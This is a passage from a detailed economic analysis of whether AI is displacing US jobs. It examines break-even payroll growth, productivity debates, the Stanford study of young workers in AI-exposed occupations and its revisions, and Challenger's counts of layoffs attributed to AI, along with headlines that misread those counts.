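| St. Louis Fed | 2026 | 15,000 to 87,000 |
| Oxford Economics | August 2026 | 50,000 |
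| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | 50,000 |
| Bank of America | December 2026 | 20,000 |

Part of the spread in breakeven estimates comes from the formula. The version in the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth*, which Bick applied again in 2026, multiplies population growth by the participation rate and omits the effect of a falling rate on the existing population. Bick writes that gradual changes in participation hardly affect the result. That is true of his formula, but with the missing term included, a decline in participation of a quarter of a point a year from aging would lower his whole range by about 55,000 jobs a month, to between −40,000 and 32,000.

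The population figures are a bigger problem, since nobody counts departures reliably. The Congressional Budget Office first projected net immigration of 175,000 a month for 2025, then cut that to 34,000. In Bick's formula, a revision of that size lowers break-even job growth by about 80,000 jobs a month. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) finds that using population estimates from different dates changed its break-even estimate by up to 66,000 jobs a month during the immigration surge of 2022 to 2024.

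The unemployment rate provides a rough check on estimates of break-even job growth, the pace that keeps unemployment steady. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in February that job growth could not be far from break-even or unemployment would have been rising. Payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month over the year to September, and unemployment in November was half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. Break-even growth for 2026 is therefore probably below 50,000 jobs a month.

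Unemployment rose by about half a percentage point between January and November 2025. The Chicago Fed's estimates put payroll growth below break-even, the rate needed to keep unemployment steady, for 2025 and above it by the second quarter of 2026. So labor supply doesn't explain all the weakness in 2025. Employers' demand for workers also fell short. AI could be one of the reasons, but a break-even calculation can't identify them.

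### How break-even estimates can hide displacement

Using a low break-even figure to dismiss concerns about AI is also somewhat circular. If AI displaced 30,000 people a month and all of them stopped looking for work, participation would fall, and a break-even estimate that adjusts for lower participation would fall by nearly 30,000 too. Job growth would then look adequate. Cheremukhin and his colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell in real time how much of a fall in participation reflects economic conditions.

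Employ America's method is less vulnerable to this, because displaced workers lower their group's employment rate whether or not they look for new jobs. The share of prime-age adults with jobs averaged 80.7 percent in 2024, and it was the same in March 2026 and again in November. Payroll growth had slowed from over 100,000 jobs a month in 2024 to less than half that. If displacement were the main reason for the slowdown, the share of prime-age adults with jobs should have fallen, unless other people were finding work at the same rate.

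PIMCO makes the opposite mistake when it calculates that unemployment would have been about 5.6 percent in July 2026 if participation had stayed at its December level. This counts everyone missing from the labor force as unemployed, including people who appear to be missing only because of the new population controls and people who have reached retirement age. Adjusting for both effects lowers the July figure to about 4.9 percent. For November, after participation had partly recovered, the same calculation gives about 4.1 percent, almost exactly the published rate.

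### The November figure and its margin of error

Economists expected a gain of 90,000 jobs in November, but the reported figure was a loss of 6,000. That gap of 96,000 is smaller than the 122,000 needed for statistical significance, so the surprise could be noise.

Sampling error matters more now because growth is slower. The error depends on the total number of jobs, about 160 million, so it has not shrunk with the monthly gains. The 122,000 threshold implies a standard error of about 74,000. With that error, if payrolls were truly growing by 150,000 a month, BLS would report a loss about one month in fifty. At 50,000 a month it would report a loss one month in four, and at 10,000 nearly every other month. The San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* says that a month of zero job growth once "set off alarm bells" but could now be consistent with expectations.

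Murray and Vidangos wrote that one or more monthly losses as large as 100,000 would not be unusual in 2026, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026). There had already been such a loss in February, which BLS first reported as 92,000 jobs and later revised to 156,000. Payrolls then rose by 214,000 in March. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, charts these swings and calls the latest revisions "brutal". But the revisions cut October's gain only from 165,000 to 144,000, and that cut, like September's, is within the sampling margin.

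Averages over several months are steadier, though revisions affect them too. The average gain over three months fell from 137,000 in the October report to 47,000 in the next, because a strong August had dropped out of the average, BLS had revised September and October down, and November was weak. J.P. Morgan had forecast that gains in 2027 would stay at or above the 137,000 average. The newer average is close to the roughly 49,000 jobs a month that the Center for American Progress (2026) calculates from BLS projections for the next decade.

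### What the industry figures show

If AI were behind the slowdown, the effect might appear first in industries that mostly employ office workers. The evidence from those industries is mixed. Baker finds a plausible case for substantial losses in only one major sector, insurance. It lost 77,200 jobs, or 2.6 percent, in the year to November. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, counts thirteen monthly declines in a row, a run that is unlikely to be noise.

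Over the same year, professional, scientific and technical services gained 103,600 jobs, or 1.0 percent. This sector includes lawyers, accountants, engineers, programmers and consultants, many of whom do work that AI can help with. Employment fell by 4.9 percent in film and 1.6 percent in publishing, but Baker notes that both industries have also been consolidating, and film has added jobs for three months.

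BLS assigns each workplace to an industry according to its main activity, so the insurance figure mixes claims handlers with salespeople and managers. If an insurer outsources its claims processing, the insurance industry loses those jobs and another industry may gain them, even if software hasn't replaced anyone. The figure also doesn't show how many people insurers would have employed without AI. To test for displacement, researchers would need to compare insurers that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, or compare occupations exposed to AI with less exposed ones at the same companies.

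Growth in professional services does not prove that AI is harmless, either. Companies that adopt AI may hire consultants and engineers to install it, and those hires could outnumber the junior programmers or translators whom the same sector no longer needs. Spending on AI can also add jobs outside offices, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing grow in November. AI's net effect on payrolls includes these gains, so it differs from displacement, which counts only the losses.

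Slow labor force growth can't easily explain one finding in the Burning Glass comparison, that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. A shortage of immigrants should, if anything, have held back construction and restaurants more than offices. Demand has evidently shifted away from white-collar work. AI is a plausible cause, but so are the interest rates and earlier overhiring that the researchers mention. The 1.5 million figure is weaker evidence than the 700,000 because it also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old pace.

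Some of the overall weakness came from government payrolls, which fell by 153,000 in October 2025 alone. Without that drop, job growth over the 12-month period that includes October would have averaged about 61,000 a month instead of 48,000. Health care accounted for 31,000 of the 48,000.

### From weak hiring to AI productivity

People also cite these payroll figures in a debate about productivity. Output growth is roughly job growth plus growth in output per job, so if output keeps growing at the same pace while job growth slows, measured productivity must grow faster.

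David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that two years of 2.3 percent economic growth should have added about 155,000 jobs a month, but the economy added only 48,000. Over a year, the shortfall of 107,000 a month adds up to about 0.8 percent of all jobs, so output per job grew about 0.8 percentage point a year faster than his calculation assumes. Kelly attributes the shortfall mainly to a lack of available workers after the reversal of immigration policy.

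A lack of workers can explain why hiring slowed without raising unemployment, but it can't by itself explain why output kept growing, because fewer workers would normally produce less. St. Onge and Antoni are right that something raised output per worker. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is among those who think it was AI. The case rests partly on the benchmark revision, which lowered the estimate of job growth in 2025 but not the estimate of output. The same output must therefore have required fewer workers than previously thought, at a time when companies were adopting AI quickly.

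The revision removed 403,000 jobs from the year's growth, or about 0.25 percent of all jobs, and so added only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in labor productivity (output per hour worked) in 2025. Productivity growth has risen by more than that over a longer period, from 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck. Luck directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

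Luck doubts that AI is the reason productivity growth has sped up. He finds that it sped up because growth in labor input, mostly hours worked, slowed by about 1.3 points a year while output grew at about its earlier pace. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2009, when employers cut hours faster than output fell, and Luck thinks the current pattern looks more like 2009.

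His preferred explanation is labor hoarding. Many companies kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to return, and later let their workforces shrink. To test this, he compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 had the sharpest slowdown in hours afterward. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries would slow their use of labor or speed up their productivity growth.

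The industry data end in 2024, however, so they can't show whether AI raised productivity in 2025 and 2026, the period that matters most for Brynjolfsson's argument. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes fast-growing output per worker in a few AI-heavy industries whose payrolls are shrinking. That fits an AI effect better than Luck's earlier data do. But if an industry cuts staff and maintains its output, its output per worker rises whatever the reason for the cuts.

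Luck's more recent evidence is a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity, which grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain. The San Francisco Fed's measure also removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

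Luck argues that companies investing heavily in labor-saving technology should have more capital, yet measured capital growth has slowed. He acknowledges, however, that official figures might be missing a great deal of intangible capital, such as new software and reorganized ways of working. Brynjolfsson's earlier work on what he calls the productivity J-curve deals with this kind of hidden investment. It predicts that a new technology will seem to do little for productivity while companies reorganize around it, and that the gains will appear later. The two economists therefore disagree partly about intangible investment, which neither can observe directly.

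Murray and Vidangos make another point that is easy to misread. With almost no labor force growth, they write, any growth in the economy's potential output "will need to come entirely from productivity growth". This is not evidence about AI, because it follows from arithmetic and would be just as true if productivity growth slowed to half a percent a year.

### The budget office's adjustment

In February 2026, CBO included an effect of AI on productivity for the first time in its baseline, the projection of the economy and the federal budget under current law. Luck sees this as a bet on the optimists' reading and warns that federal borrowing could be up to $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent productivity gains prove temporary.

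The AI adjustment is much smaller than Luck's $2.2 trillion suggests. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the adjustment adds 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. CBO's rule of thumb is that a 0.1-point change in productivity growth changes the total deficit over ten years by about $300 billion. Luck's figure corresponds to a change of more than 0.7 point because it assumes that the entire labor-driven part of the recent acceleration disappears, and most of that part is unrelated to the AI adjustment.

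Luck also writes that his industry comparison rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, and that forecasts now assume effects of that kind. An extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year is too small to be such an effect. It is also an assumption about the next ten years, so it isn't evidence that AI had already raised productivity or slowed hiring in 2025. Even if employers used the whole gain to employ fewer people instead of producing more, payroll growth would be at most about 13,000 jobs a month lower, roughly an eighth of the shortfall that Kelly calculated.

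## The employment decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs

When employers lay off few people but also hire few, workers in their early twenties suffer most because they still need to be hired. If companies are using AI in place of junior staff, the loss should appear in this group first, and it could be large there but barely change total national employment. Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), looked for this loss in the payroll records of millions of Americans. In August 2025, their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline began in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later versions of the paper reported 16 percent and then 19 percent, but the 19 percent figure measures something different from the first two. None of the three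 figures is an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### What the 13 percent compares

The records come from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, whose clients employ more than 25 million people. The economists kept only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month since January 2021. That left 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The household survey reaches only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young programmers or young customer service agents reliably. But compared with the country as a whole, the ADP sample has too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants.

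The economists ranked occupations by exposure score and split them into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers and customer service agents are among the most exposed, and nursing aides are among the less exposed.

The 13 percent compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for young workers at the same firms. The economists fitted this equation separately for each age group:

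log(expected employment) = firm-by-group effect + firm-by-month effect + group-by-month effect

The firm-by-group effect accounts for stable staffing differences within a firm, such as a bank having more analysts than janitors. The firm-by-month effect absorbs anything that changes staffing across the whole firm, such as a bad quarter. The group-by-month effect, which is the result of interest, is the change in employment in the most exposed jobs since October 2022, relative to the change in the least exposed jobs.

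Suppose a firm had 100 young workers in AI-exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. A relative decline of 13 percent could mean that the exposed jobs fell to 87 while the others stayed at 100. It could also mean that the exposed jobs stayed at 100, with none lost, while the others grew to 115.

The firm controls remove only shocks that affect all of a firm's jobs equally. If companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back on programmers alone, the estimate still includes that cutback.

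### From 13 percent to 19 percent

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a new headline measure, which drops the firm controls and compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed group. Their employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

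| Data through | Comparison | Firm controls | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth | Yes | 13% |
| September 2025 | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth | Yes | 16% |
| June 2026, revised data | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth | Yes | 5%, not statistically significant |
| July 2025 | Top two fifths with bottom three | No | 15% |
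| June 2026 | Top two fifths with bottom three | No | 19% |

On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, but on the original measure it shrank, so the figures 13, 16 and 19 don't show a steady acceleration. The economists had improved the way they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupations, which affected roughly 30 percent of the sample. When they applied the 2025 method to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 log points to 5.3. (Log points are close to percentages when changes are small.) If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 5.3 log points about one time in four.

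But the result depends on which firms are included. Under looser rules, the decline for the most exposed fifth is 6.8 log points and statistically significant. The second most exposed fifth shows a larger decline, of 11 to 13 log points, under either set of rules. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of the revision, acknowledges that the firm-controlled estimates have become more sensitive to such choices. Without firm controls, the most exposed fifth trails the least exposed by 18 or 19 percentage points. Much of the gap may therefore come from slow growth at the kinds of firms that employ young people in exposed jobs.

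The 2025 percentages also contain a small conversion error. The reported 16 percent came from an estimate of 15 log points, which is a fall of 14 percent (1 − e^−0.15). The 16 percent is the least exposed group's growth relative to the most exposed (e^0.15 − 1). The original estimate of 11.7 log points likewise converts to a fall of 11 percent.

### How the finding became a headline

Reason's *No, These New Studies Don't Show an AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Coming* quotes the Wall Street Journal's headline on the study: "There Is Now Clearer Evidence AI Is Wrecking Young Americans' Job Prospects." The journalist Derek Thompson had considered the debate settled against that view, but after seeing the study he wrote that he was thinking of changing his mind. His headline began "The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People."

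HR Dive kept the word "relative" but left out a hedge. In their abstract, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) called their evidence "consistent with the hypothesis that" AI was beginning to have a disproportionate impact on entry-level workers. HR Dive wrote that the findings "show" this impact, and began its quotation just after the hedge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an official review of research, correctly describes employment in exposed jobs as falling for younger workers. But it presents this as a sign of AI adoption's effects, and the payroll data don't identify which firms have adopted AI.

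The shortest version of the claim is that AI has cut entry-level jobs by 13 percent. That changes the finding in several ways:

- It turns a relative decline into an absolute one. As Reason pointed out, young employment in the two most exposed fifths had fallen by 6 percent by July 2025.
- It extends the most exposed occupations to all entry-level work. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only 1.9 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses.
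- It treats an age group as a type of job. The data record how old people are, not whether their positions are junior, and a 25-year-old may already have been promoted.
- It names AI as the cause, which the economists say they can't establish.

People also misread the study as reassuring. It finds no widespread displacement across all ages, but young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample. If exposed jobs for young workers had grown as fast as less exposed ones, the age group would have more jobs, by about 12 percent of its 2022 size. That is roughly 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, total employment would barely change.

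### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that a general slowdown in hiring can look like one aimed at young workers. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year.

Say there are 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, so 400 are aged 22 to 25. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have arrived, so the youngest group has shrunk by 25 percent, to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 is the same size as before, because people who turned 26 have replaced those who turned 31. If the 65-year-olds retire, total employment falls by only 100 out of 4,400, or 2.3 percent, yet the whole loss appears among the young, even though employers did not target them.

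Both authors work at Google, where Curto Millet is chief economist and Iscenko leads work on AI and the economy. Google sells AI products and benefits if people blame something else for lost jobs. Their arithmetic is right, but it shows only why a hiring slowdown hits the youngest hardest, not why hiring slowed. The numbers would be the same if employers had frozen hiring because AI could do the work.

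The study also compares young workers in more exposed jobs with young workers in less exposed ones. A hiring freeze that hit every occupation equally would shrink the youngest group in both, so much of the effect would cancel out. Some might remain because exposed jobs more often require a degree. During a freeze, workers a warehouse hired at 19 still age into its 22-to-25 group, while an accounting firm has to hire graduates to fill that group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this and found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

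In a milder and more realistic version of the example, employers permanently cut their hiring of 22-year-olds from 100 a year to 80.

| Year after the cut | Workers aged 22–25 at end of year | Change from start | Hires as share of group at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | −5% | 20% |
| 2 | 360 | −10% | 21% |
| 3 | 340 | −15% | 22% |
| 4 | 320 | −20% | 24% |
| 5 | 320 | −20% | 25% |

Hiring falls only once, but the group keeps shrinking for four years as each smaller intake replaces a full-sized one. A gap that widens every year therefore does not prove that its cause is getting stronger. Over the same period, the hiring rate climbs back to its original 25 percent, although employers still hire a fifth fewer people than before, because the number of young workers in the denominator has fallen by the same proportion.

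The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that the hiring rate for early-career workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, and attributed the recovery to a smaller employment base. It would therefore be a mistake to cite that rate as a sign that the problem was over.

### Timing and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022, are a more likely cause of the decline than AI. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked that March and April and fell sharply for the rest of the year, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. By June 2023, almost half of the eventual fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. For AI to have caused that early fall, companies would have had to replace junior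 staff within about six months of ChatGPT's release, before OpenAI offered a version with the security guarantees that large businesses wanted.

They also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to explain if AI is mainly replacing juniors. But postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

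They base their argument partly on low AI adoption, citing Census Bureau figures in which only 12 percent of large businesses used AI in the third quarter of 2025. But *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), explains that until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used "to produce goods and services". Surveys of workers find much wider use, at over 40 percent. The Census figure probably understates how many offices were using AI, but that doesn't show that they had reorganized around it by early 2023.

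In February 2026 the Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They found that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Both sides draw on the same 2020 study of interest rates and occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate changes harm workers more when their tasks are easy to automate, but tasks easy to automate before 2020 aren't necessarily the ones language models can do. The Stanford economists used the study's estimates for each occupation, which are coarse, aren't specific to young workers and mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries. When they later controlled for these estimates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers changed only from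 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

With firm controls, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that the earlier fall came at least partly from other causes. The later start makes AI a more plausible cause of the remaining decline, since the technology was much better and more common by then. But the reply relied on the firm-controlled estimates, which weakened in the August revision.

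Tucker finds that hires of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, not in 2024. The timing fits the launch, but the drop came before most employers could have made much use of the technology. Tucker also estimates that interest rates explain at most about a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment up to mid-2025. The headline of Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) therefore has the same weakness as headlines that blame AI. The timing of the postings shows that something other than AI started the decline, but it doesn't show that interest rates account for most of it.

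### The pandemic and education

Reason questioned 2022 as a starting point, quoting Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute, who noted that technology companies had made record profits during the pandemic and suggested that they may have been readjusting since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for a pandemic boom using firms whose records go back to 2018. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had reversed the earlier rise. The further drop of about 17 points took young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level, so overhiring alone can't explain it.

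Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is not significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

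### Evidence from government data

Tucker used government records that link workers to employers. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, statistically adjusted early-career employment fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. The decline was mainly due to reduced hiring. The figure is close to the original 13 percent, but it covers ages 22 to 24 and whole industries, so it includes a bank's receptionists and security guards as well as its analysts.

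National surveys show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, young employment grew only 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the difference isn't statistically significant. In the ADP data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources closely match for professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where young employment in exposed jobs grew much faster in the survey than in the ADP data.

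Part of the problem, as with labor force participation, is that the Census Bureau had revised the population estimates it uses to weight the survey, mainly to account for immigration. If each respondent counts equally, the gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, but is still far smaller than ADP's. The ADP sample may exaggerate the national decline, perhaps because some young people have found work at newer or smaller firms that it misses.

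Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the household survey and have since extended their figures into 2026. Since early 2023, the number of workers under 30 has fallen by 9.3 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations and risen by 3.0 in the least exposed quarter. The number of young workers without a bachelor's degree has fallen by 16.2 log points in the most exposed quarter.

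### What Denmark adds

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers about AI chatbots to official Danish records of employment and pay, then compared employers that had adopted AI with employers that hadn't. They found the same early-career decline in exposed occupations as in the United States, but the employers that had adopted AI weren't driving it.

This is the strongest evidence against reading the American gap as an AI effect. The same pattern appeared in another country, where researchers could check the cause, which can only be inferred from the US payroll data. But the evidence isn't decisive. An employer can hold off hiring because it expects AI to improve, or lose customers to a competitor that uses AI, and in both cases the jobs disappear at a firm that hasn't adopted it. Firms that adopted AI may also have already been growing faster. And American research on such firms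 suggests the opposite, that they slowed their hiring of junior staff.

### Similar declines after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the pattern is new. Using the same kind of government records as Tucker, they compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed and other industries, from the year before ChatGPT to the end of 2025. The changes, in log points, were:

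| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| 35–44 | +2.3 | about +7.0 | about −4.7 |

Subtracting the older workers' difference from the younger workers' gives −17.8, the amount by which young workers in exposed industries fell behind. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure scores to earlier downturns and found −16.8 after the 2001 recession and −19.3 after the recession of 2008 and 2009. Both recessions happened long before employers could have used language models to replace trainees.

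So a relative decline of this size can happen without AI. The industries now classed as exposed have lost young workers disproportionately before. In those earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while their employment now appears to have held steady or grown slightly. There has also been no recession since 2022, and the recent decline is unusually large compared with other periods without a downturn.

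Economists at the St. Louis Fed still attribute young workers' worsening prospects mostly to the business cycle, because slow hiring hurts young people even when layoffs are low. In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, they add that growing demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share of the decline. Unlike displacement, this demand can keep a graduate out of a job that a person still does, because the job now requires knowledge of machine learning.

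### What is left of the finding

Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs has fallen behind since 2022. Payroll and government records both show this, though the size of the gap nationally is uncertain. Meng and Chen's estimate from the household survey shrinks from 12.7 log points to a statistically insignificant 2.0 when they give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

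The evidence is also fairly consistent that the cause of the decline is reduced hiring. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. A Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), found that fewer people were moving into these occupations from outside the workforce, and that layoffs weren't the main reason for the decline. Layoff statistics would therefore miss most of it.

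The best reason to suspect AI is that employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it, with no comparable decline where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this by classifying occupations with data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The relationship was steadily weaker for older workers. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in public data, but their estimate was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends.

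AI has therefore plausibly contributed to the decline, more plausibly since 2024 than before, but nobody has measured its share. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs at ADP's clients is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Attributing all of that gap to AI is no better supported than attributing none of it.

### Unemployment by college major

In 2025, many commentators took a table from the New York Fed as simpler proof that AI was already replacing young programmers. Among recent graduates, the unemployment rate was 6.1 percent for computer science majors and 7.5 percent for computer engineering majors, compared with about 3 percent for art history majors.

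The figures were for 2023. The monthly household survey doesn't ask graduates what they studied, so the New York Fed gets its rates by major from the annual American Community Survey, whose results come out much later. The table could show at most the very beginning of an AI effect. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of large businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services, and technology companies were still cutting back after the pandemic. With firm controls, even the Stanford economists find no notable decline until 2024.

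The comparison with art history is misleading too, because a low unemployment rate doesn't mean graduates are finding work in their field. An art history graduate who works in a café counts as employed, while a computer science graduate who holds out for a programming job counts as unemployed.

The newer quarterly figures combine recent graduates of all majors. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares that rate with 4.2 percent for all workers and calls the gap close to the widest on record. But this compares people in their twenties with workers of every age. In slightly older New York Fed figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet quote, recent graduates had a lower unemployment rate (4.8 percent) than all workers aged 22 to 27 (7.4 percent).

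The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be the main reason. That conclusion assumes that AI mainly threatens graduates' jobs, but customer service and clerical work are also highly exposed, and many people in those jobs never went to college. In Dominski and Lee's figures, young workers without a degree had larger losses in exposed occupations than those with one.

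## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

If AI reduces employment mainly because companies hire fewer young people, layoff figures will leave out most of the loss. Yet one of the most quoted numbers on AI and jobs is a count of planned layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

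### How Challenger compiles the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) adds up the cuts in nearly 450 individual layoff plans, for a total of 153,074. CME Group (2025), an exchange operator that publishes notes on economic data, describes the source as mass-layoff data from state labor departments. The count evidently also includes company announcements, because some of the plans extend years into the future.

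Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) divides the year's job cuts among 28 categories, from bankruptcy to natural disaster. The categories add up to the total of 1,206,374, so each cut is counted only once. When a company blames AI, weak sales and a merger together, Challenger must pick one category or divide the cuts between them. Another category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", had 20,219 cuts in 2025. Adding these would have raised the year's AI total by 37 percent.

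| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

Employers attributed 2.6 times as many announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts grew faster, more than quadrupling, because total cuts fell by 41 percent. More than half of that fall came from government, where DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, had led to huge cuts in 2025. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12 percent.

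The monthly figures swing too much to track how fast AI is taking over work. They reached a record in May, had fallen 97 percent by October and then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. A few large announcements can cause such swings. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 6,949 technology cuts and 5,711 insurance cuts for November. Even if employers blamed AI for all of them, at least 8,300 of the month's AI cuts must have come from other industries. Many of those cuts probably came from Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so the jobs may take years to disappear.

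### Announced cuts are not lost jobs

Headlines often report these planned cuts as jobs already lost. The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (2026) titled an article *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* ("Americans have lost more than 200,000 jobs because of the adoption of AI"). The figure is Challenger's total of job cuts that employers have announced and attributed to AI since 2023, now 214,218. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, wrote that "more than 75,000 jobs were shed" in November, but that was the number of cuts employers had announced.

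The Executive Brief's *AI now drives 40% of layoffs as 2026 cuts surge past 2025* (2026) presents one month's share of announced cuts as a share of all layoffs. The headline's claim that cuts have surged past 2025 is true only of cuts attributed to AI. Total announced cuts from January to May were 43 percent lower than a year earlier, according to CME Group (2026).

An announced cut may not mean that anyone loses a job. CME Group explains that announced plans can include closing vacancies or withdrawing earlier hiring plans, and that companies may carry them out at once, later or never. Companies may also rely on attrition (not replacing people who leave), and some of the cuts are early retirements.

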